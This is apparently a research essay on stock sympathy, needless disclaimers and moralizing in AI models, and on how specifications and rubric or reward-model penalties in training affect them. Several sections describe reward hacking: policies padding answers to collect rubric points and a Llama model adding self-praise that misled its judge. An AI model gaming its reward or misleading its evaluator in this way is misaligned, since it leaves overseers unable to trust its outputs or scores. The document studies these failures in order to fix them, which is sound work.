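According to Newsroom America, OpenAI is exploring new training methods to help models learn its five values and plans to share results in future updates.

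### The worked examples

Specifications also contain sample answers, which probably matter more than their place in the document suggests, because a judge deciding what "empathetic" means is likely to look at the answer the developer marked as correct.

In one of OpenAI's 2025 examples, a user whose father died last year is still having a hard time and feels that friends are tired of hearing about it. In the approved answer, the assistant says it is sorry for the loss, reassures the user that it is natural to still be thinking about him, and acknowledges how isolating the friends' impatience can feel. It then suggests a support group, a therapist, a journal or a project in the father's memory, before offering to listen. Up to its last sentence, the answer fits Gueorguieva and colleagues' template. In their letters it is roughly XVPA, followed by an offer of assistance, which has no letter.

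The approved answer mentions the friends, and its suggestion of planting a tree is a nice one. But the user only feels that the friends are tired of the subject, and the answer never suggests finding out whether they are. Friends often go quiet because they don't know whether the subject is welcome, so the answer could have advised the user to ask one friend who knew the father for an evening of stories about him. Most of its sentences would also fit a divorce with only a noun changed.

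OpenAI paired this answer with one it rejected, in which the assistant remarks that friends aren't therapists and that the user can either dwell on the loss or move forward. OpenAI comments that this ignores the user's emotional state. Nearly anyone would prefer the approved answer, but the pair shows only that warmth is better than coldness, which a model with scripted sympathy has already learned. To teach it not to use the script, OpenAI would have to reject a warm stock answer in favor of a warm answer written for this user. It did something similar in the encryption example, where it rejected both too little enthusiasm and too much.

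Mowshowitz makes the related criticism that many of the 2026 edition's new examples have answers that are right for several reasons at once, so they don't show a model or a reader what to do in a hard case.

Some stock phrases recur within the 2025 document. OpenAI offers "it's completely understandable to feel overwhelmed by the situation" as sample wording for conversations about mental health, and the approved answer to a user considering suicide uses the same words. Two other approved answers mention "people who care deeply about you and want to help". At least seven of the approved answers to unhappy users begin by saying sorry.

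Fixed wording has a place when someone's life may be at risk. The number of a crisis line should be the same every time, and OpenAI notes that some risky situations call for specific language. But those seven answers also include replies to a user who feels a little lonely and to one who is fed up with friends. A model trained on all seven could learn to open its reply to any sad message the same way.

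Other examples are much better. One user complains about being grounded for coming home 15 minutes late, and another dreads Monday. Both approved replies sympathize without an apology or a referral. When a user gets dizzy on standing up, the approved answer explains the likely cause and makes its referral specific enough to act on by recommending a doctor if the dizziness is sudden, frequent or severe.

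The most useful example for teaching caveats answers the same question with and without one. A user in the United States asks whether Black lives matter, then whether all lives do. The approved answer to the second question is yes, with a note that some people have used the phrase to reject the Black Lives Matter movement. Another user asks in Korean whether all lives matter, without the earlier question, and the approved answer is just yes. OpenAI comments that there should be no disclaimer without the earlier context. A model can learn when to include a caveat from a pair like this, but not from an instruction to add disclaimers or to avoid them.

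### Whether written rules change behavior

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman et al., 2025) tested whether models follow the specifications that their developers publish. It splits a specification into separate statements about behavior, generates prompts to test each one, and has language models judge the answers. The judges include the developer's own models, since the researchers reason that a model should at least satisfy its developer's rules when its developer's own models are judging. Across 16 models from six developers and more than 100 statements, they found systematic inconsistencies, with compliance gaps of up to 20%.

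This shows that publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it, but not how much difference the rule made. A model that rarely moralizes may have learned that from the specification or from human raters who disliked being lectured. To measure the rule's effect, researchers would need to compare the model with a version trained without the rule.

OpenAI's own tests have the same limitation. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which announced the February 2025 edition, calls for a default conversational style that is warm, empathetic and helpful. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* reports that the company was testing adherence with AI-generated, expert-reviewed prompts covering routine and complex situations, and that it ran a pilot study with more than 1,000 users. Early results showed improvement. But newer models tend to be better at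 following instructions in general, and overall adherence could improve while adherence to one section got worse. A test of warmth could also favor the formula if its judge saw one sympathetic reply at a time, as the raters did in the study by Gueorguieva and colleagues.

More informative evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026), an Anthropic study that compared ways of teaching good behavior to older Claude models. The models were tested on fictional dilemmas in which they could misbehave. Training on cases similar to the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people facing their own ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehavior on the test to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution also helped, as did training on stories about AIs behaving well.

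If the same is true of wording, a developer who trains a model on carefully rewritten replies to grieving users may get good replies to grieving users but the old script for someone who has just lost a job. Teaching the model why the script fails people could carry over better. It's far from certain that the result applies to wording, though. In a dilemma, a model has to choose between actions, and understanding the reasons can change the choice. A stock opening is more like a verbal habit. People who know why they should stop saying "um" still say it, and a model might similarly keep adding disclaimers even if it can explain why they are useless.

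In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* of December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the experiment, in which one kind of training carried over and another did not. But a developer should not assume that a well-explained principle will work outside the situations in its training examples.

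### Prohibitions and reasons

A list of prohibitions is easy to check. Two judges will nearly always agree on whether an answer contains "as a large language model". In 2025, OpenAI defended its specific defaults partly on the grounds that they are predictable. A model could in theory work out many of them from broader principles, but the company considered it impractical to do so on the fly. Askell and colleagues accept that rules are more predictable and easier to evaluate. They still generally prefer to cultivate values and judgment, because rules can't anticipate every situation and because training on a rigid rule can teach a model something broader and worse. They suspect that the rule about always recommending professional help has this effect.

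Bans on exact phrases may well suppress those phrases. The low rate of "as an AI" that Roongta and colleagues measured is what a successful ban would produce, but developers changed much else in the same years, so the ban may not be the cause. A ban on one wording also leaves every paraphrase available, and several released assistants have acquired new stock phrases as old ones disappeared.

A principle that comes with a reason also covers paraphrases, but its effect may depend on which reason the developer gives. OpenAI justified its guideline against hedges and disclaimers by saying that they make the interaction less efficient and that users may find them condescending. A model could address the efficiency concern by cutting a two-sentence disclaimer to four words, but the shorter version would still raise Askell and colleagues' worry about a model covering itself.

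Neither reason does much to protect the warnings that people need. A developer could write something like this instead:

> Warn readers about a danger they may not know of and could run into by following the answer. Leave out a warning that would fit any question on the subject, because readers who see it everywhere learn to skip it.

This would remove the sentence about not being a food safety expert and keep the one about rice left out overnight. It is harder to apply than a list because the judge has to estimate what the reader knows. A nurse and a worried parent may need different warnings about the same drug, and two judges may disagree about what either reader needs. Contrasting examples like OpenAI's pair about "all lives matter" would probably help, if they cover many subjects and the model isn't tested on the same ones.

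*Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers have little independent guidance on writing a specification. It offers some guidance of its own and notes eight open problems.

No study seems to have isolated the effect of the specification's wording on formulaic value-signaling. A developer could test this without much difficulty by giving four copies of one model the same amount of training on the same prompts. The first copy would have no rule about stock wording, the second a list of banned phrases, the third a principle with its reason, and the fourth the same principle with contrasting examples. The developer would then count needless caveats, missing warnings, unrequested moral advice and sympathy templates on subjects not covered in training. Comparing the second and third copies would show whether reasons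 work better than lists, and the fourth would show how much of the benefit depends on examples.

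## Adding negative items to the rubric

A developer can enforce a rule against stock wording by adding a negative item to the rubric, such as one that deducts points when an answer ends with a stock disclaimer. But the disclaimer often earns points under other items in the same rubric, so the developer first has to work out how many points to deduct.

### How large the penalty has to be

Let $P$ be the sum of a rubric's positive weights and $N$ the sum of its negative weights with their minus signs removed. If $S$ is the points an answer earns minus the points it loses, the reward formula that Mahmoud and colleagues use simplifies to

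$$R = \frac{S+N}{P+N}$$

HealthBench, OpenAI's set of medical conversations with rubrics by physicians, divides $S$ by $P$ instead. Both versions rank the answers to any one question in the same order. They also give the same GRPO advantages, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group. It also makes no difference to the arithmetic whether the rubric subtracts 3 points for "includes a stock disclaimer" or adds 3 for "avoids stock disclaimers".

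The rubric for the aching wrist gave 5 points for a correct answer, 3 for showing concern and 2 for mentioning professional help. If the developer adds a negative item of weight $p$ for stock wording, the plain correct answer scores $(5+p)/(10+p)$ and the stock answer scores $10/(10+p)$. The plain answer scores higher only if $p$ is greater than 5, the combined points for the two stock sentences.

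A more attentive answer might not mention a doctor and instead show concern through its advice, by explaining how to finish the planting without bending the wrist. It scores $(8+p)/(10+p)$, which is higher than the stock answer's score when $p$ is greater than 2.

| Penalty $p$ | Plain answer | Attentive answer | Stock answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
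| 5 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.63 |

A penalty of 3 is therefore enough if the policy sometimes writes the attentive answer. If it writes only plain and stock answers, which differ only in wording, a penalty below 5 has no effect and a penalty above 5 reverses the signs of the advantages. In a group of three plain answers and one stock answer, the advantages at $p=4$ are −0.58 for each plain answer and +1.73 for the stock answer, the same as without a penalty. At $p=6$ they are +0.58 and −1.73.

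If one negative item covers both stock sentences, an answer can score higher with both than with neither. At $p=4$, the plain answer gets 9 of the 14 points, an answer with only the sympathetic sentence gets 8, and an answer with only the referral gets 7. An answer with both gets 10, because the second sentence earns points without adding to the penalty. Two separate penalties, one above 3 for the sympathy and one above 2 for the referral, would avoid this.

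The judge's mistakes raise the minimum penalty needed. If the judge catches a share $d$ of the answers with stock wording and wrongly flags a share $f$ of those without, the wording increases the average penalty by $p(d-f)$, so $p$ must exceed $5/(d-f)$. For example, if the judge catches 70% and wrongly flags 10%, the penalty must exceed 8.3.

But a large penalty can make wording count for more than correctness. Suppose an answer gets the wrist advice wrong but has well-tailored sympathy and a specific referral. At $p=6$ it earns 3 + 2 + 6 = 11 points, one more than a correct answer with the stock sentences. It's usually better to reduce the points the stock sentences earn. If concern and professional help are worth half a point each, a penalty of 1.5 is enough for the plain answer to score higher, and a correct answer still beats a wrong one whatever the wording.

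*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that would reveal this problem. It is the largest share of the score that an answer can keep after failing one core item and satisfying everything else. If correctness is the only core item in the wrist rubric, the share is 50% without a penalty, 69% with a penalty of 6, and 33% with the smaller weights. Experts make such mistakes too. Aich and colleagues found that in 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics, the weights tended to favor requirements that a panel of simulated experts considered less essential.

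### What the rubrics in use reward

The medical rubrics in the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues had no negative weights, but they did have *absence items*, which work like negative items by giving credit when something unwanted is missing. One example is "The response does not fabricate any eligibility criteria." Absence items carried only 8.6% of the weight, and presence items carried nearly all the rest. Safety disclaimers alone, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider before doing anything, carried 8.4%, almost as much as all the absence items.

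Training increased the satisfaction rate for the disclaimer items from 25.6% to 60.4%, the largest rise in any category. For absence items it fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The judges who worked without the rubric, and who mostly preferred the original model, scored both models' answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
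| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model satisfied more than twice as many disclaimer items, but the judges rated its answers slightly less safe. They had instructions to mark down answers that lacked important warnings, so they would have had reason to reward the extra disclaimers if these had helped.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found that answers to the same question tended to be longer when they satisfied more disclaimer items (a correlation of 0.42, higher than for any other single category). But they did not train a model with those items removed, and they ran each training setup only once. They call adding negative items a natural next step.

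They suggest that presence items dominate because it's easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it can go wrong. This is true of factual errors, which can take any form, but much less true of stock caveats, since a developer who has measured its model's habits already knows which ones to penalize. Having doctors write the rubrics doesn't solve the problem. HealthBench's doctor-written rubrics have a larger share of absence items, 22.5% by weight, but they also give 18.6% of the weight to safety disclaimers.

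### Penalties that changed little

*Rubrics as Rewards* found that leaving out its pitfall items made little difference. The paper suggests that a language model writing pitfalls in advance has trouble predicting which mistakes the policy will make. That is one reason to write penalties during training instead.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested negative weights more directly. The researchers trained the small open model Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured how appropriate its answers were, using physician-written criteria that were kept out of training. One example is whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly or buries it in text. The model scored 54.1 before training and 26.0 after ordinary rubric training. One variant tripled the weight of critical items, gave no credit for formatting or duplicate items, and turned items about needless medical tests into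 1-point penalties. The model trained this way scored 25.3, no better than with ordinary rubric training.

The size of the penalty may explain part of this. The one medical rubric the paper describes in detail has 32 items worth 233 points in total, or about 7 each. A 1-point penalty is far too small to cancel an item of that size, and only 2.6% of the items became penalties. The science rubrics already had negative weights, but ordinary training still lowered appropriateness by 11.2 points on a separate four-part scale.

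Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, tried heavier rubric weights with the same medical dataset and base model as Mahmoud and colleagues. In one run, a language model raised the weights of the absence items. In another, they added two general items to every rubric, one for factual correctness and one requiring that "every part is needed, with nothing repeated, padded, tangential". GPT-5.4 then compared the trained models' answers with the original model's, without a rubric.

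| Rubric | Wins on the medical test set | Wins on HealthBench | Mean length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.1% | 7.1% | 9,195 |
| Heavier absence items | 8.5% | 6.3% | 9,106 |
| Two general items added | 4.3% | 18.5% | 8,457 |

The original model's answers averaged 2,432 characters, so neither change reduced the padding much. Raising the weights probably failed because few of the absence items were about padding. For example, giving more weight to an item against inventing eligibility criteria does not discourage a third reminder to see a doctor.

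The general item covers padding, but it gives the whole answer a single pass or fail. An answer with ten needless sentences fails, and it still fails after the policy learns to leave out nine of them. If every answer in a group fails, the item has no effect on the advantages. A developer could avoid this by penalizing each kind of needless sentence separately, so that removing any one kind improves the score.

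### Rules against a particular habit

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, the OpenAI paper with items for apologies and judgmental language, gave an early method for choosing weights. The researchers added a weighted sum of such items to the score from a preference reward model. They had a model write ideal, slightly flawed and unacceptable answers to the same requests, then set the weights by fitting them rather than by hand, so that the better answers got higher total scores. A preference reward model may give a moralizing refusal a higher score, and the penalty has to outweigh that difference too. The main results concern the whole set of rules, so they don't show what the penalty for judgmental language achieved by itself.

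Several later rules target a model's praise for its users or itself. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), Huang, Zhuang and colleagues examined answers from early training runs and found that the policy was exploiting the rubric. They wrote a separate rubric against habits such as the model complimenting the question at the start or praising its own answer, and used it in later training.

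He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, ran into the second habit while training Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. The model had begun adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge into giving it credit. The researchers trained a better judge and added two items to every rubric. One required the response to be clean, "without any weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation", and the other required it to be complete. They report that these items solved the problem and that the self-praise and overlong answers returned when they removed the items, but they give no counts for this comparison.

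The rule against self-praise is easier to apply than a rule against stock caveats. A judge can penalize every instance of self-praise because hardly anyone needs an assistant to tell them that its answer is perfect, but readers sometimes do need a caveat.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI's 2025 technical report on its Kimi K2 model describes rules that forbid opening compliments and sentences explaining why an answer is good. The report also warns that the rules can favor confident, assertive answers even when the question is ambiguous, because they penalize disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong". Such a hedge is useless in an answer about the boiling point of water. But if a user describes a wild mushroom and asks whether it's edible, a model trained to leave out its uncertainty could get someone poisoned.

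### Canceling credit instead of subtracting points

A response can make up for a subtracted point by earning one elsewhere. To prevent this, a developer can make a single violation cancel credit the response earned on other items. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, does this with its pitfall items. If the judge confirms a violation, the response loses its credit for the positive items and for a correct final answer. Huang and colleagues describe a similar veto.

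He and colleagues went further, giving a reward of 1 to an answer that satisfied the whole rubric and 0 to any other. Their model scored 58.1 on the benchmark, compared with 53.6 when it was trained with partial credit. But the benchmark also counts only answers that satisfy every item, so it favors a model trained this way.

With a veto, the developer doesn't have to calculate a threshold, but the judge's mistakes do more damage. If the judge takes a necessary warning for a stock caveat, an excellent answer scores the same as a useless one. A strict veto also makes ties more common. If all the answers in a group break a rule, they all score 0 and the policy learns nothing from them, even if one is much better than the rest.

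*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a compromise called ProRubric. Before training begins, a language model sorts the items for each question into two to five groups, called dimensions. It describes what a good answer achieves in each dimension and ends the description with a *failure clause*, a condition that cancels the dimension's credit whatever else the answer contains. If $W_k$ is the weight of dimension $k$, the reward amounts to

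$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k\,(1-f_k)\prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here $q_i$ is 1 if the answer complies with item $i$ and 0 if not, and $f_k$ is 1 if the failure clause applies. Because of the product, a dimension earns credit only when the answer complies with all its items. In practice, the judge reads the description and gives one verdict on each dimension.

In the wrist example, one dimension could cover the advice and another the care shown to the user, with 5 points each. The second might have the clause "Fails if the concern or referral would fit any injury." The stock answer then fails the second dimension and scores 0.5, however many similar kind sentences it adds. But the plain answer also scores 0.5, because it shows no concern, so the clause removes the reward for stock sentences without penalizing them. The developer could penalize them by putting all the items in one dimension,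 but then a correct answer with one stock sentence would score 0, the same as a wrong answer.

Before training with this reward, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how much each edit changed the reward, on a 100-point scale.

| Edit to the answer | Ordinary rubric | Same items, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a rubric item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
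| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

The failure clauses penalized the needless test, which grouping alone hardly did. Under the ordinary rubric, removing an answer's most important recommendation and adding an irrelevant term could raise its score by about 6 points. A policy trained on that rubric could easily learn to omit a warning that someone needed.

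The smaller model scored 36.8 for appropriateness after training with ProRubric and 26.0 after training with the ordinary rubric. It also covered slightly more of the HealthBench criteria with ProRubric. For the larger Qwen3-8B, the scores were 45.8 and 29.5. Most of the improvement probably came from grouping, since the smaller model still scored 34.5 with the failure clauses removed. Across three training runs of each version, scores ranged from 34.5 to 39.8 with the clauses and from 33.6 to 35.8 without them, so the clauses may have added a couple of points or very little. An even simpler variant, in which the judge read the original list and gave one overall score, reached 36.7.

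None of these versions returned to the untrained model's score of 54.1. An answer can still earn credit in one dimension after failing another, so adding material can raise its score. ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, fewer than the 11,700 under the ordinary rubric but more than three times the original length.

A failure clause can also produce formulaic answers. In one of the paper's examples, a question about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, an answer fails on communication if it "ends without a summary reinforcing the key safety message". That requirement is reasonable for someone who may be bleeding internally. But if a model writes such clauses for thousands of questions, the policy could learn to end every medical answer with a safety summary, because an answer without one would fail a whole dimension.

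### Scoring individual sentences

The general item against padding failed partly because it judged the whole answer at once. FORK, the method that Ryu and colleagues developed, judges each sentence instead. A judge decides whether the sentence is factually correct and whether it contributes enough to the rubric to count as necessary. *Precision* is the share of sentences that pass both tests, and *recall* is the ordinary rubric score. With equal emphasis on the two, the reward is

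$$R = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

This reward is high only if both parts are high, so a long answer can't make up for many useless sentences by covering every item. Sentences that address the same item share its credit, so repetition is less likely to count as necessary.

The results were much better than with heavier weights. The trained model's answers beat the original model's on 68.0% of the medical test questions and 74.1% of the HealthBench questions, and they averaged 3,533 characters.

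But FORK uses the rubric to determine which sentences are necessary, so it can protect a stock sentence that satisfies a rubric item. Suppose the plain answer about the wrist has four useful sentences. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5, so its reward is 0.67. The stock sentences satisfy the items for concern and professional help, so the judge would probably count both as necessary, and the stock answer would get 1.0. FORK removes only padding that satisfies no rubric item, so the developer still has to fix the items that reward stock sentences.

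The paper's sample answers fit this account. A user asked whether allergies could be causing a cough that had lasted all winter. The model trained on the standard rubric answered the question several times and ended each answer with "Stay well!" FORK's model answered once, but still recommended a healthcare provider or medical attention four times. At least one recommendation was sensible for a cough that long, but four were more than the user needed.

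FORK judges sentences separately but combines the results into one reward for the whole answer, so GRPO makes the good advice less likely along with the boilerplate. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) instead assigns rubric verdicts to the individual steps of a solution. On reasoning problems, this improved accuracy by 4.28 points when the rubric had only pitfall items and by 2.86 when it had only suggestions. Penalties may therefore benefit more than rewards from being applied to the right passage. Nobody seems to have tried this with stock caveats, which should be easier to locate than a mistake in a proof because they often take up a whole sentence.

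### Wording an item that spares needed caveats

Aich and colleagues list nine ways in which a rubric can fail. Three are especially relevant here: an item can be too subjective for judges to agree on, so rigid that it rejects good answers, or easy to satisfy without doing what its author wanted. The table compares four possible items for the wrist question, applied to three sentences:

- **A:** "I'm not a doctor, so please consult a professional with any concerns."
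- **B:** "See a doctor if your fingers go numb."
- **C:** "Since you were gardening, it may be worth having a doctor look at that wrist."

| Negative item | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a doctor | Penalized | Penalized | Penalized |
| Contains "consult a professional" | Penalized | Spared | Spared |
| Contains an unnecessary caveat | Depends on the judge | Depends on the judge | Depends on the judge |
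| Gives a disclaimer or referral without saying what sign or danger should prompt it | Penalized | Spared | Penalized |

The last item is the best of the four because it penalizes only referrals that repeat the user's own details without adding any information. But a policy could get around it by memorizing a list of alarming symptoms and adding it to every answer. In the cough example, the model trained on the standard rubric warned about hives, a swollen tongue and fainting, which are specific signs that nothing in the question suggested.

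The developer could add that the user's situation must make the danger plausible, but then the judge has two things to check. Mahmoud and colleagues examined 53,447 cases in which a judge had wrongly given credit, and found that the most common mistake (32.9%) was giving credit for meeting one part of a requirement that had several. A judge told to penalize a referral "when nothing in the message calls for one" might similarly penalize a referral without checking whether the message calls for it. The policy would then learn to drop necessary referrals.

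It is safer to decide in advance which warnings a question needs. The expert who labels the test prompts can do the same for some of the training prompts, and each warning can then have its own item. For the question about how long cooked rice keeps, the rubric might be:

- **+5:** Gives a correct number of days.
- **+4:** Says to throw away rice left out overnight, because reheating does not destroy the toxin.
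- **−3:** Includes any other disclaimer, warning or referral.

| Answer | Points out of 12 | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Days and overnight warning | 12 | 1.00 |
| Days, overnight warning and stock disclaimer | 9 | 0.75 |
| Days only | 8 | 0.67 |
| Days and stock disclaimer | 5 | 0.42 |

The needed warning adds more to the score than the penalty subtracts, so a policy that can't yet tell the two caveats apart scores higher by keeping both than by dropping both. If the penalty were 5, dropping both would score higher. The drawback is that the expert may forget to list a useful warning, and the third item would then penalize answers that include it. The developer can reduce this risk by having a second expert read the warnings the current model produces and add any that belong on the list.

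The same approach works for moralizing and scripted sympathy. For the user choosing between a shelter and a breeder, a negative item could be "Tells the user which choice is more ethical, although they did not ask." The answer could still mention that adoption can save a life. For the father whose dog died, the item could be "Offers comfort that would read the same if he had lost his job." The judge can check this by imagining the substitution, which is easier than deciding whether the comfort is sincere.

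A judge can also score negative items backwards. Mahmoud and colleagues instruct theirs at some length to report whether the unwanted behavior occurred, not whether the answer was good. A concise answer should therefore get "false" on the item "Is overly verbose". If the judge instead returns "true" because it rates the answer as good, the answer is penalized. A developer can avoid the problem by writing every item so that "true" is good, as V-Rubrics does.

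Asking another model to review the items is not enough. When Aich and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.8 a mix of sound rubrics and rubrics with a deliberately added fault, it correctly diagnosed 56.7% of the rubrics and recognized only 18% of the sound ones as sound.

Testing the items on edited answers, as ProRubric does, is more reliable. ProRubric also tried adding one broad item to every rubric, covering whether the answer addressed the question, stayed in scope and suited the asker. This item had a large weight, between a fifth and half of the original total. Appropriateness under the ordinary rubric rose from 26.0 to 34.2, so even a crude item can help if it carries enough weight.

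But their tests showed that the item mostly detected added material. The training judge failed 54.0% of the untrained model's answers on it, and when a stronger model checked a sample of those verdicts, it judged about half unwarranted. Adding rubric terms to the answers raised the failure rate to 81.7%, while deleting the key sentence raised it only to 57.1%. An item like this would reduce padding but do little to keep a model from dropping a necessary warning.

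A developer can run the same test on saved answers before training. Adding a stock disclaimer should lower the reward, deleting a needed warning should lower it more, and paraphrasing should leave it almost unchanged. If deleting the warning about rice left out overnight barely changes the reward, the developer should add a rubric item for that warning before adding a penalty for caveats.

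## Updating the penalties while the model trains

A negative item penalizes a habit somebody has already noticed, but a model can pick up new habits during training. A fixed rubric also becomes less able to distinguish between answers as the model improves. *EvoRubrics* (2026) describes how the items in a fixed rubric may be so strict at first that nearly every answer scores low, while later most answers satisfy most items and the scores hardly differ. Any shortcut that still earns a point can then determine which answers training reinforces, as the two stock sentences did in the wrist example.

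One remedy is to keep updating the list of penalties based on the model's current answers. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called Dynalize. The method adds penalties to a preference reward model's score, so it also works without a written rubric.

### How Dynalize works

The main experiment trained an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, to write a counselor's next reply in a conversation. The reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences. At each of 200 training steps, the policy wrote 16 replies to each of 32 conversations, and the list of penalties changed as follows:

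1. Every five steps, a language model called the *proposer* read 32 recent replies, two from each of 16 conversations. It also saw their reward-model scores, whether each reply's advantage was positive or negative, and the current penalties.
2. The proposer looked for faults in the replies with positive advantages, because training was already making the others less likely. It wrote each fault as a negative item and had to find it in at least two conversations.
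3. A second check discarded any candidate that a current penalty already covered. At most one new penalty joined the list.
4. A smaller model, the judge, checked every new reply against the whole list.
5. A penalty left the list when none of the sampled replies triggered it any longer.

The proposer ran in the background, so training did not have to wait for it. The reward for a reply $y$ in conversation $x$ at step $t$ was

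$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5\sum_{j \in B_t} h_j(x,y)$$

$r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score, $B_t$ is the current list, and $h_j$ is 1 if the judge finds fault $j$ in the reply and 0 otherwise. Under the formula that converts score gaps into preferences, a gap of 0.5 corresponds to a predicted 62% chance that psychologists choose the higher-scoring reply. One detected fault cancels a lead of that size, and three cancel a lead that corresponds to 82%.

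Suppose someone writes, "I snapped at my sister again last night," and the policy produces four replies. The scores below are invented. Baldo and colleagues compute each reply's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward, without dividing by the standard deviation.

| Reply | Reward-model score | Hits | Penalized reward | Advantage without penalties | Advantage with penalties |
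|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Okay", a long restatement, two questions | 1.4 | 3 | −0.1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| "Okay", one good question | 1.1 | 1 | 0.6 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| One good question | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | +0.5 |
| A vague remark | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.7 | −0.2 |

The penalties reverse the advantage of the first reply and make the plain question the best of the four. The second reply keeps its advantage of +0.2 even though it starts with "Okay". The group averages one hit per reply, so the penalty lowers the mean by as much as it lowers this reply's reward. A reply loses advantage only if it has more hits than its group's average. The vague remark gains advantage because it has no hits.

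The proposer receives many replies at once, so it can detect that most start with "Okay". But the judge evaluates each reply separately, so it penalizes every "Okay", including those nobody would mind.

### What the penalties changed

Baldo and colleagues tested the models on MindEval, a benchmark in which one language model plays a patient for ten turns and another rates the counselor from 1 to 6. These are the averages over the last quarter of training:

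| Quality | Reward model alone | With Dynalize |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy and competence | 3.54 | 3.73 |
| Ethical and professional conduct | 3.98 | 4.32 |
| Assessment and response | 3.37 | 3.72 |
| Therapeutic relationship | 3.51 | 3.79 |
| AI-specific communication | 2.52 | 3.66 |
| Overall | 3.39 | 3.84 |

The fifth quality is whether replies sound natural and avoid repeated phrases and formulaic structure. It accounts for about half of the overall gain, but the other four also improved, so the more natural wording did not come with worse counseling. The model's score from the reward model was only slightly lower, at 0.92 against 1.00.

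Some of the difference comes from how long training ran. Without penalties, the overall score peaked at 3.69 and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising. Stopping training at that peak would have avoided 0.30 of the 0.45-point gap without any penalties. With Dynalize, the overall score peaked at 3.92.

Without penalties, the share of replies starting with "Okay" rose during training from almost none to about 60% on conversations outside the training data. With Dynalize, it rose in the same way until a penalty for conversational filler was added.

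By the end of training, the model trained without penalties triggered more than four of Dynalize's 20 penalties in an average reply, while the model trained with them triggered fewer than two. This comparison is biased toward Dynalize because its model had trained against the same descriptions and the same judge, so the MindEval scores are better evidence that the replies improved. Without penalties, the count almost tripled during training, so it must have started at roughly one and a half. Dynalize therefore seems to have kept the model close to where it started, mainly by stopping habits from becoming more common.

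In a second experiment, the policy wrote short stories scored by a reward model trained on readers' preferences. Without penalties, the word "galactic" eventually appeared in almost every story, whatever the prompt. Over the last quarter of training, the policy averaged 60.8 out of 100 on a creative writing benchmark with Dynalize and 56.0 without it.

Baldo and colleagues also tried counseling conversations in which the policy wrote up to four replies in a row. Without penalties, the benchmark score still rose and then fell, and some of the same faults appeared, such as asking several questions at once. This happened even though the reward model's input included the earlier replies, which might have led it to score a repeated opening lower. Dynalize kept the score high here too, although it applied each penalty only once per conversation. Four replies with the same stock opening therefore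 received the same penalty as one, so the penalty is a weak deterrent to repetition within a conversation.

### New formulas or old ones found late

The 20 counseling penalties come with dates, so it's possible to look for signs that the policy replaced one formula with another. Several habits appear more than once:

| Habit | Steps at which a penalty was added |
|---|---|
| Explaining the science or purpose of something unasked | 25, 57, 102, 162, 177 |
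| Restating at length what the user said | 30, 117 |
| Hedging an observation or a question | 87, 112 |
| Reassuring the user that an exercise is easy or low-stakes | 167, 182 |

The descriptions differ in where the explanation appears. The penalty from step 25 is for padding an assigned activity with research findings or neurobiology. Step 102's is for a mini-lecture on why a symptom matters, step 162's is for explaining how a technique works on the body, and step 177's is for explaining a tool before proposing it.

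This could be substitution, where the policy learns to lecture in one place after being penalized for it in another. Or the policy may have been doing all these things for a long time before the proposer found them.

The run without penalties helps separate the two readings, since that model never had a penalty to evade. A habit that the reward model encourages by itself should be common in that run, while a replacement formula should be rarer there than in the penalized run, at least for a while. The model trained without penalties averaged more than four hits per reply, which shows that the reward model encourages many of these habits by itself. "Okay" grew at the same pace in both runs until the penalty arrived, so it was an old formula found late, not a replacement.

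The way the proposer samples should also make discovery slow. If a habit occurs in 5% of replies, regardless of the conversation, about half of the samples will contain it in two different conversations. For a habit in 1% of replies, only about 4% of samples will, so the proposer would need 25 attempts on average, or 125 training steps, to find it. Because the proposer can add only one penalty at a time, it tends to penalize the most common faults first.

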